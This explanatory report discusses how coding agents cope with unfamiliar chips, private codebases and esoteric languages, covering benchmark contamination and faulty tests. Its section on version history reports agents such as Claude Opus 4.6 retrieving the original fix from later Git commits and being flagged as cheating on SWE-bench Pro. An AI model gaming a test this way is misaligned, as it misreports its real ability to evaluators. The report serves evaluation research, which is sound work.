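The agent then received the engineers' four instructions and wrote a kernel with them. Its first version never finished because the program and the chip's loop hardware were both changing the same counter. The second version got 90.6% of the output right, and the third got all of it right after a memory address was corrected. The engineers' design dates from January 2026, after Gemini 3 Pro's release, so the model can't have learned those instructions in training. This is a single kernel with a person involved, but it shows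 an agent using instructions that were new to it within one session.

### What the agent already knew

On BOOM, the ordinary RISC-V processor, GPT-5.2 solved all ten tasks, taking between 3 and 12 rounds to reach a correct program. In their preprint, Nie and colleagues observe that agents working on BOOM "rarely invoke the ISA lookup tool" (ISA means instruction set architecture) and rely on what they already know about RISC-V. In the later version of the paper, the team tests this by removing the instruction manual from the prompt. The agent still solved both tasks they tried, multiplication and quicksort, a sorting algorithm.

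When the team instead removed the description of memory, quicksort failed. This makes sense because RISC-V instructions are the same everywhere, so the model can recall them from training, but it has to read where this setup stores its data. Two tasks with one run each are very little evidence, but the results are consistent with the agent's habit of not reading the manual.

The score of 10 out of 10 also makes the contrast with the accelerators look larger than it is. The BOOM tasks are short classic programs, not parts of neural networks, and most of them share their names with programs in RISC-V's public test suite. GPT-5.2 may therefore have known the tasks in addition to the instruction set.

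These results weaken the claim that the agents had "never seen" Coral's instruction set. Coral's new elements are its particular combination of RISC-V extensions and its memory layout. Familiarity with RISC-V can also mislead agents, since the advice for Coral lists floating-point vector instructions as non-existent, although the standard RISC-V vector extension includes them. On Coral's composite tasks, models often fell back on scalar instructions, which handle one number at a time, and their programs timed out.

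Even PLENA isn't entirely new. Its instructions for putting a constant into a register look like RISC-V's ADDI and LUI with a prefix, split large constants the same way and use a register that always holds zero. The tasks also use standard mathematics. The new parts are mainly the instructions for moving and multiplying blocks of a matrix, and the rules for where the blocks go.

The documentation's dates also help distinguish what a model remembers from what it learns by reading. OpenAI gives the end of August 2025 as GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff. The paper that introduced PLENA dates from September 2025 and Google's announcement of the Coral NPU from October, while AMD's architecture manual had reached revision 1.4 by June. GPT-5.2 could have trained on AMD's manual, but probably not on the main descriptions of PLENA or Coral. Since it did worst on AMD's NPU, memorizing manuals probably doesn't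 explain its better scores on the other chips. The dates don't rule out that it trained on earlier code in a public repository.

A small extra experiment suggests that a chip's popularity helps agents little when its language is obscure. NVIDIA's graphics processors are the most widely used AI chips, but the company doesn't document SASS, their lowest-level instruction set, so the team used an unofficial tool to extract a brief description of it. With that description, GPT-5.2 solved three of 50 simple tasks, and the other three models solved none. An agent did far better on PLENA, a little-known chip with a long manual, though the comparison is rough because SASS may also be harder to write than PLENA's language.

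### Correct kernels and fast kernels

Most of these results concern whether a kernel works, and the results on speed are mixed. On PLENA, the agents' kernels for normalization, a rescaling step in neural networks, were mostly up to about 20% faster than the compiler's, but their kernels for some other simple operations on large inputs were up to 40% slower.

The biggest improvement was Gemini 3 Flash's end-to-end success on Coral, where its code ran in 4,206 cycles, compared with 33,371 for the compiler's. Gemini calculated the normalization constants in advance, which removed slow decimal arithmetic from the innermost loop. This is a standard technique for neural networks that use whole numbers, but Coral's young compiler didn't apply it. Like Opus 4.5 on Hume's chip, Gemini applied a known technique to a machine it hadn't practised on.

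For comparison, a member of Google's Coral team supplied hand-written kernels for one type of convolution, an operation common in image processing. The agent's kernels were correct but took 8, 30 and 63 times as many cycles as the hand-written ones at the three sizes tested. At the two larger sizes, they were also slower than the compiler's.

The gap shows how far the agent was from expert knowledge of the chip, but not how well it learns. The chip's own developers wrote the human kernels, and they didn't need to work from a short manual in 15 rounds. A fairer comparison would be with engineers new to Coral who have the same documents, but the study didn't include any.

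### Meta's KernelEvolve and the proprietary MTIA chip

Meta faces the same problem in its data centres, where it uses its own accelerator, MTIA, alongside chips from NVIDIA and AMD. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by a Meta team, describes the system that writes kernels for all of these chips. A language model generates many versions of a kernel, and the system tests each one and selects which to develop further. The model can be Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own.

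Meta states on its engineering blog that "no public LLM has been trained on MTIA code", because the chip is proprietary. The KernelEvolve paper makes a weaker claim, that MTIA's architecture and programming model are "largely absent" from public training data. Meta knows what code it has released, but it can't inspect every other company's training data, and Meta's engineers have published papers on the chip's architecture since 2023. The blog's claim was still plausible for the code itself, at least until the KernelEvolve paper appeared and described many of MTIA's special commands by name.

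KernelEvolve supplies the missing knowledge at the time of use. Its library has more than 100 documents, with 15 to 40 for each type of chip, indexed by chip and topic. When a kernel fails or runs slowly, one part of the system analyses the errors and timings, and another uses the index to find relevant documents. For example, if the compiler doesn't recognize an MTIA command, the system adds the page on MTIA's language extensions to the model's next prompt.

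The library also contains complete example programs. Where a document refers to code in Meta's internal repository, the search tool can fetch that code too. The system keeps its earlier kernels and can start a new search from one that solved a similar problem. So even if the model never trained on MTIA code, the agent can draw on plenty of it. That is much more help than the PLENA agents had in the main KernelCraft tests, where they started with no example kernels.

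In the widest test, the team generated kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on each of three chips (NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and MTIA v3). All 480 combinations of operation and chip gave correct results. Only 160 of these involve MTIA, and the paper calls the operations, which include addition, division and cosine, "relatively simple".

The system solved everything on both the NVIDIA chip and MTIA, so the test was too easy to show whether the unfamiliar MTIA was harder for it. The result also measures whether a search eventually finds a working kernel, rather than how often the model writes one. For the six operations whose progress the paper shows, the search lasted 50 steps. The number of failed attempts on each chip would be better evidence about whether the system generalized than the final count is.

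### How much is new when the language is Triton

In these tests, the agent writes in Triton, a public kernel language first developed for graphics processors, and Meta's compiler translates the program into MTIA instructions. Models can learn Triton from extensive public documentation and code, including thousands of kernels. The KernelCraft agents had to choose every instruction and memory address themselves, whereas here the compiler makes many of those choices.

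MTIA does require some features that standard Triton lacks, including commands that pass data directly between neighbouring processing units, make those units wait for one another, and use special hardware to look up common functions in a table. A programmer can also split work between the two cores in each unit. An agent can't guess the exact names of these features, so it has to find them in the documents. But a kernel that adds two lists of numbers may need few of them, so the simple operations in the 480 combinations are a weak test of whether the agent learned the chip.

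Meta's harder kernels are better evidence. One, a one-dimensional convolution for a model that chooses advertisements, ran 6.5 times as fast as PyTorch's direct version on MTIA v3 and 2.3 times as fast on the H100. According to the paper, the MTIA kernels use the chip's special function units and direct communication. The gain is larger on MTIA partly because its standard software is less mature than NVIDIA's, so the baseline is easier to beat.

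Measuring how much the documents contribute would require comparing runs with and without them. *KernelEvolve* says that without MTIA's documents, models write Triton for graphics processors, and the result fails to compile or gives wrong answers. This is plausible for kernels that need MTIA's special commands, but there is no success rate for such runs in the paper's account of the document system, its report of the 480 combinations, or Meta's blog post. The cuts to PLENA's manual are therefore stronger evidence that documentation matters, although they come from a much smaller project.

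KernelCraft also makes a rough comparison of this kind on Coral. It adapted an existing kernel-writing system to produce C++ and ran it without the KernelCraft documents or tools. That system solved none of six cases. An agent writing C++ with the documents and advice solved four, and the full KernelCraft agent, writing in assembly, solved five. The first system also differed in other ways, so the missing documents may not explain the whole gap. The other two agents' similar scores suggest that writing in a familiar language like C++ doesn't always help much, though six cases are too few to be sure.

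MTIA also becomes less new to KernelEvolve as the system is used. According to the blog post, the system saves successful methods in its library as reusable "skills". Meta also trains smaller models on the records of past searches. A later success on MTIA could therefore draw on earlier solutions in the library or in the model's weights, so it no longer tests a first encounter with the chip.

### AccelOpt and the claim to need no expert knowledge

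*AccelOpt* (2025) seems to contradict this. It presents a system for speeding up kernels on Amazon's Trainium accelerators, and claims that experts no longer need to tell the system how to optimize for the hardware. The system proposes changes to a kernel, measures them, and keeps a memory of slow and fast versions to guide later attempts. On a set of kernels from real language models, it raised average speed from 49% to 61% of the estimated maximum on Trainium 1, and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2.

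The claim covers advice on making kernels fast, but not a description of the kernel language. An agent can partly replace the advice by trying changes and timing them. Amazon has published a manual and sample kernels for Trainium's kernel language since 2024, so the models may have seen it in training. AccelOpt also starts from working kernels, each of which shows valid commands and a correct way to arrange the data. That is much of what the PLENA agents had to work out from their manual.

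## SWE-bench and private codebases

An agent may know too little about a new chip, but with ordinary software the problem is that it may already know the code. Models have trained on so much public code that it is hard to find a codebase they don't know, and SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, takes all its tasks from popular public projects.

### How SWE-bench makes tests from repaired bugs

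SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Each project has a repository, which holds the code and all its earlier versions. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can discuss and accept. SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues that developers had already resolved in 12 Python projects.

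The agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), two sets of hidden tests then check the result. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the fix broke nothing else. The fix has to pass every test in both sets.

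Some SWE-bench tasks were unclear or unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. These 500 tasks form SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

The method produces realistic tasks with known solutions, but those solutions were public before the benchmark existed. The fix for a bug is in every later version of the project. The release notes may describe it, and the developers may have discussed it. A model can therefore learn the answer without training on SWE-bench.

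GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the issue didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's private reasoning described this parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did introduce it, so the model was using its knowledge of a later version to fix an earlier one.

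### What models can recite

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had access to the answers and had 15 turns to draw out details. A separate model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the worst cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

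- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, wrote out the corrected line of a Django username check and its exact line number.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It replied with the real fix, which also covers a missing password, although the hint didn't mention passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The real fix deleted those lines, and the prompt had already described the change. Opus 4.5 clearly knew the old code, but this is weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

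OpenAI concluded that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It published examples but didn't report how often they occurred, so the probe doesn't show how many tasks were affected.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's ID and a small part of the issue, but no access to the repository, then revealed more of the issue round by round. Human experts compared the replies with the real fix and looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

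The 65% figure is the less worrying one because it includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) also tested this ability by asking models to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. An experienced Django developer could often do that for an unfamiliar bug, and sometimes the issue text reveals the location. Naming the file shows that a model knows the project, but not that it knows the answer, as reciting the fix would.

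### Disguising a familiar repository

A model may remember a project without needing that memory to solve the task. To measure how much familiarity helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified and had agents attempt the same tasks again.

They reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without fixing the bug or otherwise changing the code's behavior. For example, Django's QuerySet could become LedgerSuite, but names from Python itself and from outside libraries stayed the same. Software between the agent and the repository translated the new names in the agent's commands back into the real ones.

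With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate fell by 14.4 percentage points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Most of the drop came from renaming, which on its own lowered the first three models' rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered them by at most two points.

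The agents also took 62% to 116% more actions on the full set. In the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues analysed, more than 80% of the extra actions were spent exploring the repository. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same fix both times.

One objection to this method is that the new names could make the work harder even for an agent that had never encountered Django. Any reader can infer something about what the class does from the name QuerySet, whereas the name LedgerSuite is misleading.

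Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, using 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) with or without the disguise, which suggests that the new names don't add difficulty. But a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, too few to distinguish reliably from chance, and the check covered only one model. Misleading names may therefore explain part of the drop on SWE-bench Verified. The disguise may also leave some of the effect of memory in place, because a model could still recognize Django from the structure of its code.

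Even so, GPT-5.4-mini kept about three quarters of its original score, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept more than nine tenths. Most of these agents' success didn't depend on familiar names, although the names helped.

### Faulty tests are a separate problem

OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks, a separate problem from memorization. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

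The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required a detail of the solution that the issue didn't state. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features the issue didn't request. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

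Tests can also be too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 fixes that an early GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench. Of these, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In 32.67% of cases, the issue text in the agent's prompt contained the complete solution, so the agent didn't need to remember anything.

Lenient tests, like contamination, raise an agent's score above its real ability, while overly strict tests push the score below it. Overly strict tests combined with contamination are especially misleading, because an agent that has memorized the original fix can use names that the tests require but the task description doesn't mention.

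The audit's numbers allow a rough check for this. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. On the full 500 tasks, that would mean passing at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. A model could probably solve some of those by guessing what the tests require, so the score doesn't prove that Claude Fable 5 remembered the fixes, but it is too high to treat as a measure of skill alone.

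### SWE-bench Pro's three sets of repositories

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe how their team at the data company Scale AI built it from 41 repositories in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Code | Tasks and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | public | public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | public | secret |
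| Commercial | 276 | 18 | private, from startups | secret |

The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The original solutions change 107.4 lines in 4.1 files on average, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines. People also rewrote the task descriptions and added the requirements and names needed to pass the tests. When Deng and colleagues left out those additions, GPT-5's success rate on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, so success without them had depended largely on guessing what the tests required.

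For the two sets with public code, protection against contamination depends on copyright licences. The projects use licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. It may, but companies can still download it. OpenAI also ran its memory probe on SWE-bench Pro and found some contamination, though the cases were much rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. *AgentSeal* instead searches public sources for the benchmark's tasks and fixes, and stresses that finding them doesn't prove a model memorized them.

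The held-out set could show whether developers have tuned their agents to the published tasks, because it resembles the public set but its tasks are secret. But Scale Labs says on its public leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, that it will not publish held-out results there. Those results wouldn't show how agents handle unfamiliar code anyway, since a model may have trained on those repositories too. The commercial set is the only one of the three whose code should be new to the models.

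### Why scores on private code are lower

Every model with comparable results does worse on the commercial set. The first five rows below come from Deng and colleagues, with public scores from runs of at most 50 turns. The other four come from Scale's leaderboards as Morph recorded them in September 2026, and all were run with the same basic harness, mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference (points) |
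|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Comparing runs with different limits can make these gaps look much bigger. Morph's table puts Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on private code. The 42.7% comes from a run with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, while the 9.1% appears to come from a much shorter one. With a 50-turn limit, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on public code, so most of the apparent drop comes from the difference in run length.

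The remaining gap could exist because agents lose the benefit of remembered code or because the commercial tasks are harder, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. Scale Labs presents the lower scores as a more realistic measure of generalization, while Deng and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of navigating a company's codebase.

Repositories differ in difficulty. In the public set, every model scored below 10% on some repositories, while some models exceeded 50% on others. The public set has 11 repositories and the private set has 18, so a few hard ones could produce a ten-point gap even if memorization played no part. A fair comparison would have to adjust for difficulty, for instance by measuring how long engineers take on tasks from each set.

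Comparing the models with each other helps a little, because they all attempt the same tasks. GPT-5.4 loses 15.7 points on the commercial tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 loses 4.8. If those tasks were simply harder, the losses might be more similar, so GPT-5.4 may have gained more from familiarity with public code. But the difference between the losses is barely larger than chance could produce, and these two models have the largest and smallest losses of the four. GPT-5.4 might also just be better at the kinds of task that are common in the public set.

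The quality of the tests is another possible cause. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro's public set. Automated screening first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, and a parallel review by software engineers found 249. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests too lenient to catch an incomplete solution. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

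That audit didn't cover the commercial set. If more of its tests reject correct solutions than the public set's do, agents would score lower on it even if they handled the code just as well. According to Morph, Scale responded in September 2026 by releasing a second version of the public set with 642 checked tasks.

The audit also makes the rapid rise in public scores harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first figure matches a GPT-5 run limited to 50 turns, and longer runs that year already scored above 40%. Better models surely explain part of the rise, but so do longer runs and better harnesses.

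### Tasks newer than the model

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using issues that developers resolved after a model's knowledge cutoff. SWE-rebench supplies such issues through an automated pipeline that, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), continuously extracts new tasks from GitHub. The 110 recent tasks in Chen and colleagues' check came from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set.

A model can't have memorized a fix written after its training data ended, but it may still know the repository. A new issue in Django, for example, concerns code that is mostly years old, so the model may already know the layout, the naming conventions and the usual causes of bugs. Such a test therefore involves the lowest level of novelty, a new task in a known environment. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that this familiarity matters. Even on the recent tasks, GPT-5.4-mini took about 8% more actions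 when the code was disguised, and the increase was larger in old, widely used repositories.

Scores on new and old tasks are also hard to compare. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the recent tasks, but the recent ones may be harder. The test constantly needs new tasks, because today's end up in the training data of later models.

Another option is to write new tasks for existing projects. DeepSWE, which *SWE-at-Scale* also describes, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Its creators wrote the solutions themselves and kept them out of the projects, so no later version contains them.

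In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) describes a similar test with 100 tasks written by practising engineers. The typical request is 148 words, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. The grader gives partial credit, and almost half of the tasks come with extra solutions for checking the grader, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott selected tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores partly reflect that choice.

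ExpertCrowd-SWE's subtitle refers to "unfamiliar codebases", but its tasks come from 87 open-source projects. Although the requests and solutions are new, the projects may be very familiar to a model, and that familiarity probably varies a lot between projects.

### Answers in the version history

An agent can also find a solution during the test. Most projects use Git, a program that records changes to the code as "commits". Testers set the files back to how they were before the fix, but the Git history may still contain later commits, including the one with the answer. The agent can search the history for a relevant function name and print the original fix. This works without web access, even if the fix was written after the agent's knowledge cutoff.

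This happened in SWE-bench Pro. Morph cites a report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, used the history in this way on 21% of 100 tasks. It also cites an audit in which Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, marked Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as having cheated on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed. Datacurve didn't flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The original SWE-agent harness hid the folder containing the history when it listed files, so the choice of harness could change a model's score without any change in its ability.

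Engineers normally read a codebase's history, for example to learn why a colleague wrote a piece of code. The problem is that the test includes history from after the task's starting point, which testers can remove while leaving the rest. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, uses a version of SWE-bench Pro's official setup modified to keep agents from finding solutions in the history. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also uses a patched version, and warns that the official one may still be vulnerable and that stronger models may find other ways around the rules.

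Keeping code private does not prevent this. If Scale prepared the commercial repositories in the same way as the public ones, their histories could also contain the answers. An agent might then succeed without solving the problem, even on code that no model had trained on. Interpreting a score on private code therefore requires knowing what the agent could read during the test as well as what it could have read in training.

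### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software

Companies also cite large projects in their own codebases as evidence of what agents can do. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, September 2026) describes how GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The new version has 800,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. Toub thinks a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use.

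The job is impressive for its size, and it is a better guide to practical value than a set of small bug fixes. It is much less useful as a test of generalization, even if no model had trained on the Copilot code, because the team was translating an existing program from TypeScript. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and any difference in behaviour would reveal a mistake. An agent that fixes a bug or adds a feature has no such reference. Both languages are also common, with large amounts of public code, so the agent could draw on a lot of practice with each.

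According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the agents also had help from automated tests and human reviewers, and the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. The team used an interface that lets the old TypeScript code call the new Rust code, so it could replace the program piece by piece and keep releasing updates. A mistake would be easier to find in one piece than in a finished program of 800,000 lines.

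The final program therefore reflects the agents, the tests and the people who corrected them. Estimating what the agents contributed would require knowing how often their first attempts worked and how much the reviewers changed. If the pull requests contained the whole program, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers must have relied heavily on the automated tests.

### Private code built from public parts

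A startup's private application may be absent from all training data and still consist mostly of familiar parts. Its developers probably wrote it in a popular language with public frameworks and organized it much as many other teams would. The new parts are the internal names, the connections between files, and the business rules, such as which customers can receive a refund.

Chen and colleagues' disguised repositories roughly imitate this situation, because the project's own names were new to the agent while Python and the outside libraries were not. Their agents coped by exploring more. If the tests are sound and the history contains no answers, success on private code shows a similar ability to find the relevant code, work out the local rules from it and make a change that follows them. On the ladder, this is a new environment of a known family, like the game ASKA for an agent trained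 on Valheim. That level of generalization is enough for a company that wants help with an ordinary web application.

The same success is weak evidence of whether the agent could learn a framework unlike any public one. A tester could investigate that at a company with its own internal framework by comparing the agent's performance on tasks that depend on the framework with its performance on tasks of similar size in the same repository that don't. Both groups would have the same code quality, documentation and test system, unlike the public and commercial sets of SWE-bench Pro. The agent would still know the programming language, and removing that advantage would require a language with very little public code.

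## Programming languages with little public code

With a language that has little public code, a tester can keep the problem the same and change only how familiar the agent is with the language. If the agent can solve the problem in Python, it knows the algorithm, so a failure in the rare language must come from the language. The comparison of public and private codebases couldn't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the problem, because the private codebases also had different tasks.

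The obvious candidates are esoteric languages, which people design as jokes, puzzles or experiments. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short problems and posed them in five such languages:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the number in the current cell.
- Befunge-98 programs lie on a grid, and execution can travel across it in four directions.
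- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays. The characters are the variables, and their dialogue does the arithmetic.

### The gap between Python and the esoteric languages

The 80 problems are split evenly into four difficulty levels, from printing a greeting to counting primes and multiplying matrices. A program must pass all six of a problem's tests to solve it. In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. In the five esoteric languages, the best score was nine out of 80 (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved a problem above the easiest level.

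An earlier version of the paper credits GPT-5.2 with the same nine solutions in Befunge-98 and the same five in Brainfuck. Either the two models tied or one of the labels is wrong.

The prompt included documentation for the language, but the models had no tools. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, although GPT-5.4 went from solving two problems to seven in Befunge-98. The examples were problems from the benchmark itself, so part of that rise may come from copying. The best method let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing each test's input, expected output and actual output. Adding a second model as a critic or planner didn't help.

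Whitespace was the only language in which no model solved any problems. Sharma and Chopra say this was because the models kept adding visible characters, which the interpreter rejected. But they also describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters, so the benchmark's interpreter may have been stricter than the language requires. The attempts might have failed anyway, since the spaces in any English text count as code.

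Sharma and Chopra interpret the gap as a failure to transfer reasoning from one language to another. The gap is certainly evidence that the models couldn't write these languages reliably from a description. But people learn a language mostly by running programs in it, and these models could do that at most a few times per problem. According to the *EsoLang-Bench* web page, coding agents with access to an interpreter were about twice as accurate, and Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

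### The same problems with tools

Later agents did far better. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, and could run programs any number of times and keep its files from one problem to the next. It had three submissions per problem and never saw the tests' inputs or expected outputs, so it had less information about the tests than the models that revised their programs without tools.

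Scores in the table are the number of problems solved out of 80. The second column gives the number of GitHub projects labelled with the language's name in May 2026, and the third gives the best score by any model without tools.

| Language | Projects | Best without tools | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 | 79 | 64 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
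| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 71 | 65 | 25 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 | 80 | 64 | 64 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | 80 | 70 | 56 | 17 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 319 of 320 problems. Two repeat sessions for each agent and language gave almost the same counts. A very low score without tools is therefore poor evidence of what an agent can do in an unfamiliar language. Newer models also have almost no room to improve on these problems. Sharma and Chopra planned to add new, private problems from November 2026.

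The same six agents score within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages here range from 11.3% to 99.7%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that ordinary coding benchmarks don't reveal differences in how well agents adapt. That is plausible, but this test's design also magnifies differences, because an agent that writes useful code early can reuse it on dozens of later problems. In one recorded session, Opus 4.6 planned its solution for the least common multiple around its earlier code for multiplication and greatest common divisors.

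### A program that writes the program

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly didn't write the code directly. They wrote a Python program, called a generator, that output the program they needed. The prompt didn't suggest this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

Adding one cell to another in Brainfuck shows how it works. The commands > and < move one cell right or left, + and - change the current cell by one, and square brackets repeat what is between them until the current cell is zero. To add cell 3 to cell 0, starting from cell 0, the program is:

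```
>>>[-<<<+>>>]
```

It goes to cell 3 and repeatedly takes one away there and adds one to cell 0. If the programmer later moves the data to other cells, every run of arrows has to change, and a single miscounted arrow breaks the program. A generator can count the arrows itself:

```python
def add_into(source, target):
    move_to(source)
    emit("[-")
    move_to(target)
    emit("+")
    move_to(source)
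    emit("]")
```

Here, `emit` adds text to the Brainfuck program, and `move_to` calculates the number of arrows needed from the current position. The agent can write `add_into(3, 0)` and build larger functions from smaller ones. This version is simplified, but the agents' generators contained functions of the same kind.

The fourth problem is to add two whole numbers. Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, and the program failed. Each memory cell can only hold values from 0 to 255, so larger numbers must be spread across several cells. Opus then wrote a generator for a program that stored each number as a row of decimal digits, with a separate cell for the sign. The generated program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests.

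To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write the languages directly. They also tried generators in other familiar languages. The table shows the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

| Agent | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator | Direct writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |

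Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply when generators were banned. Some of the drop may come from losing the command line, which the ban also took away. Agents could have used it for other things, such as running scripts that try many inputs.

It's less clear what happened in Whitespace. Sharma and colleagues say on the study's web page that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents didn't need generators there, but the paper's appendix describes an 84-line Whitespace generator that Opus built before its first problem.

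### Knowing the trick was not enough

Three weaker agents received written advice, based on the successful sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them. The advice made little difference. The agents then also received working code, but no solutions to the problems. In Brainfuck, this code included functions for arranging cells and doing decimal arithmetic. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12 solved problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only rose from 4 to 7.

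In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 11 to 64 and Sonnet from 64 to 78, which is more than Opus solved on its own. This improvement can't have come from a ready-made generator, because the only program the agents received for that language was a simulator, and they could already run an interpreter as often as they liked. They may have learned exactly what each command does from the simulator's source code, and so gained a correct world model of the language, but the study didn't test this.

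### Avoiding the novelty or adapting to it

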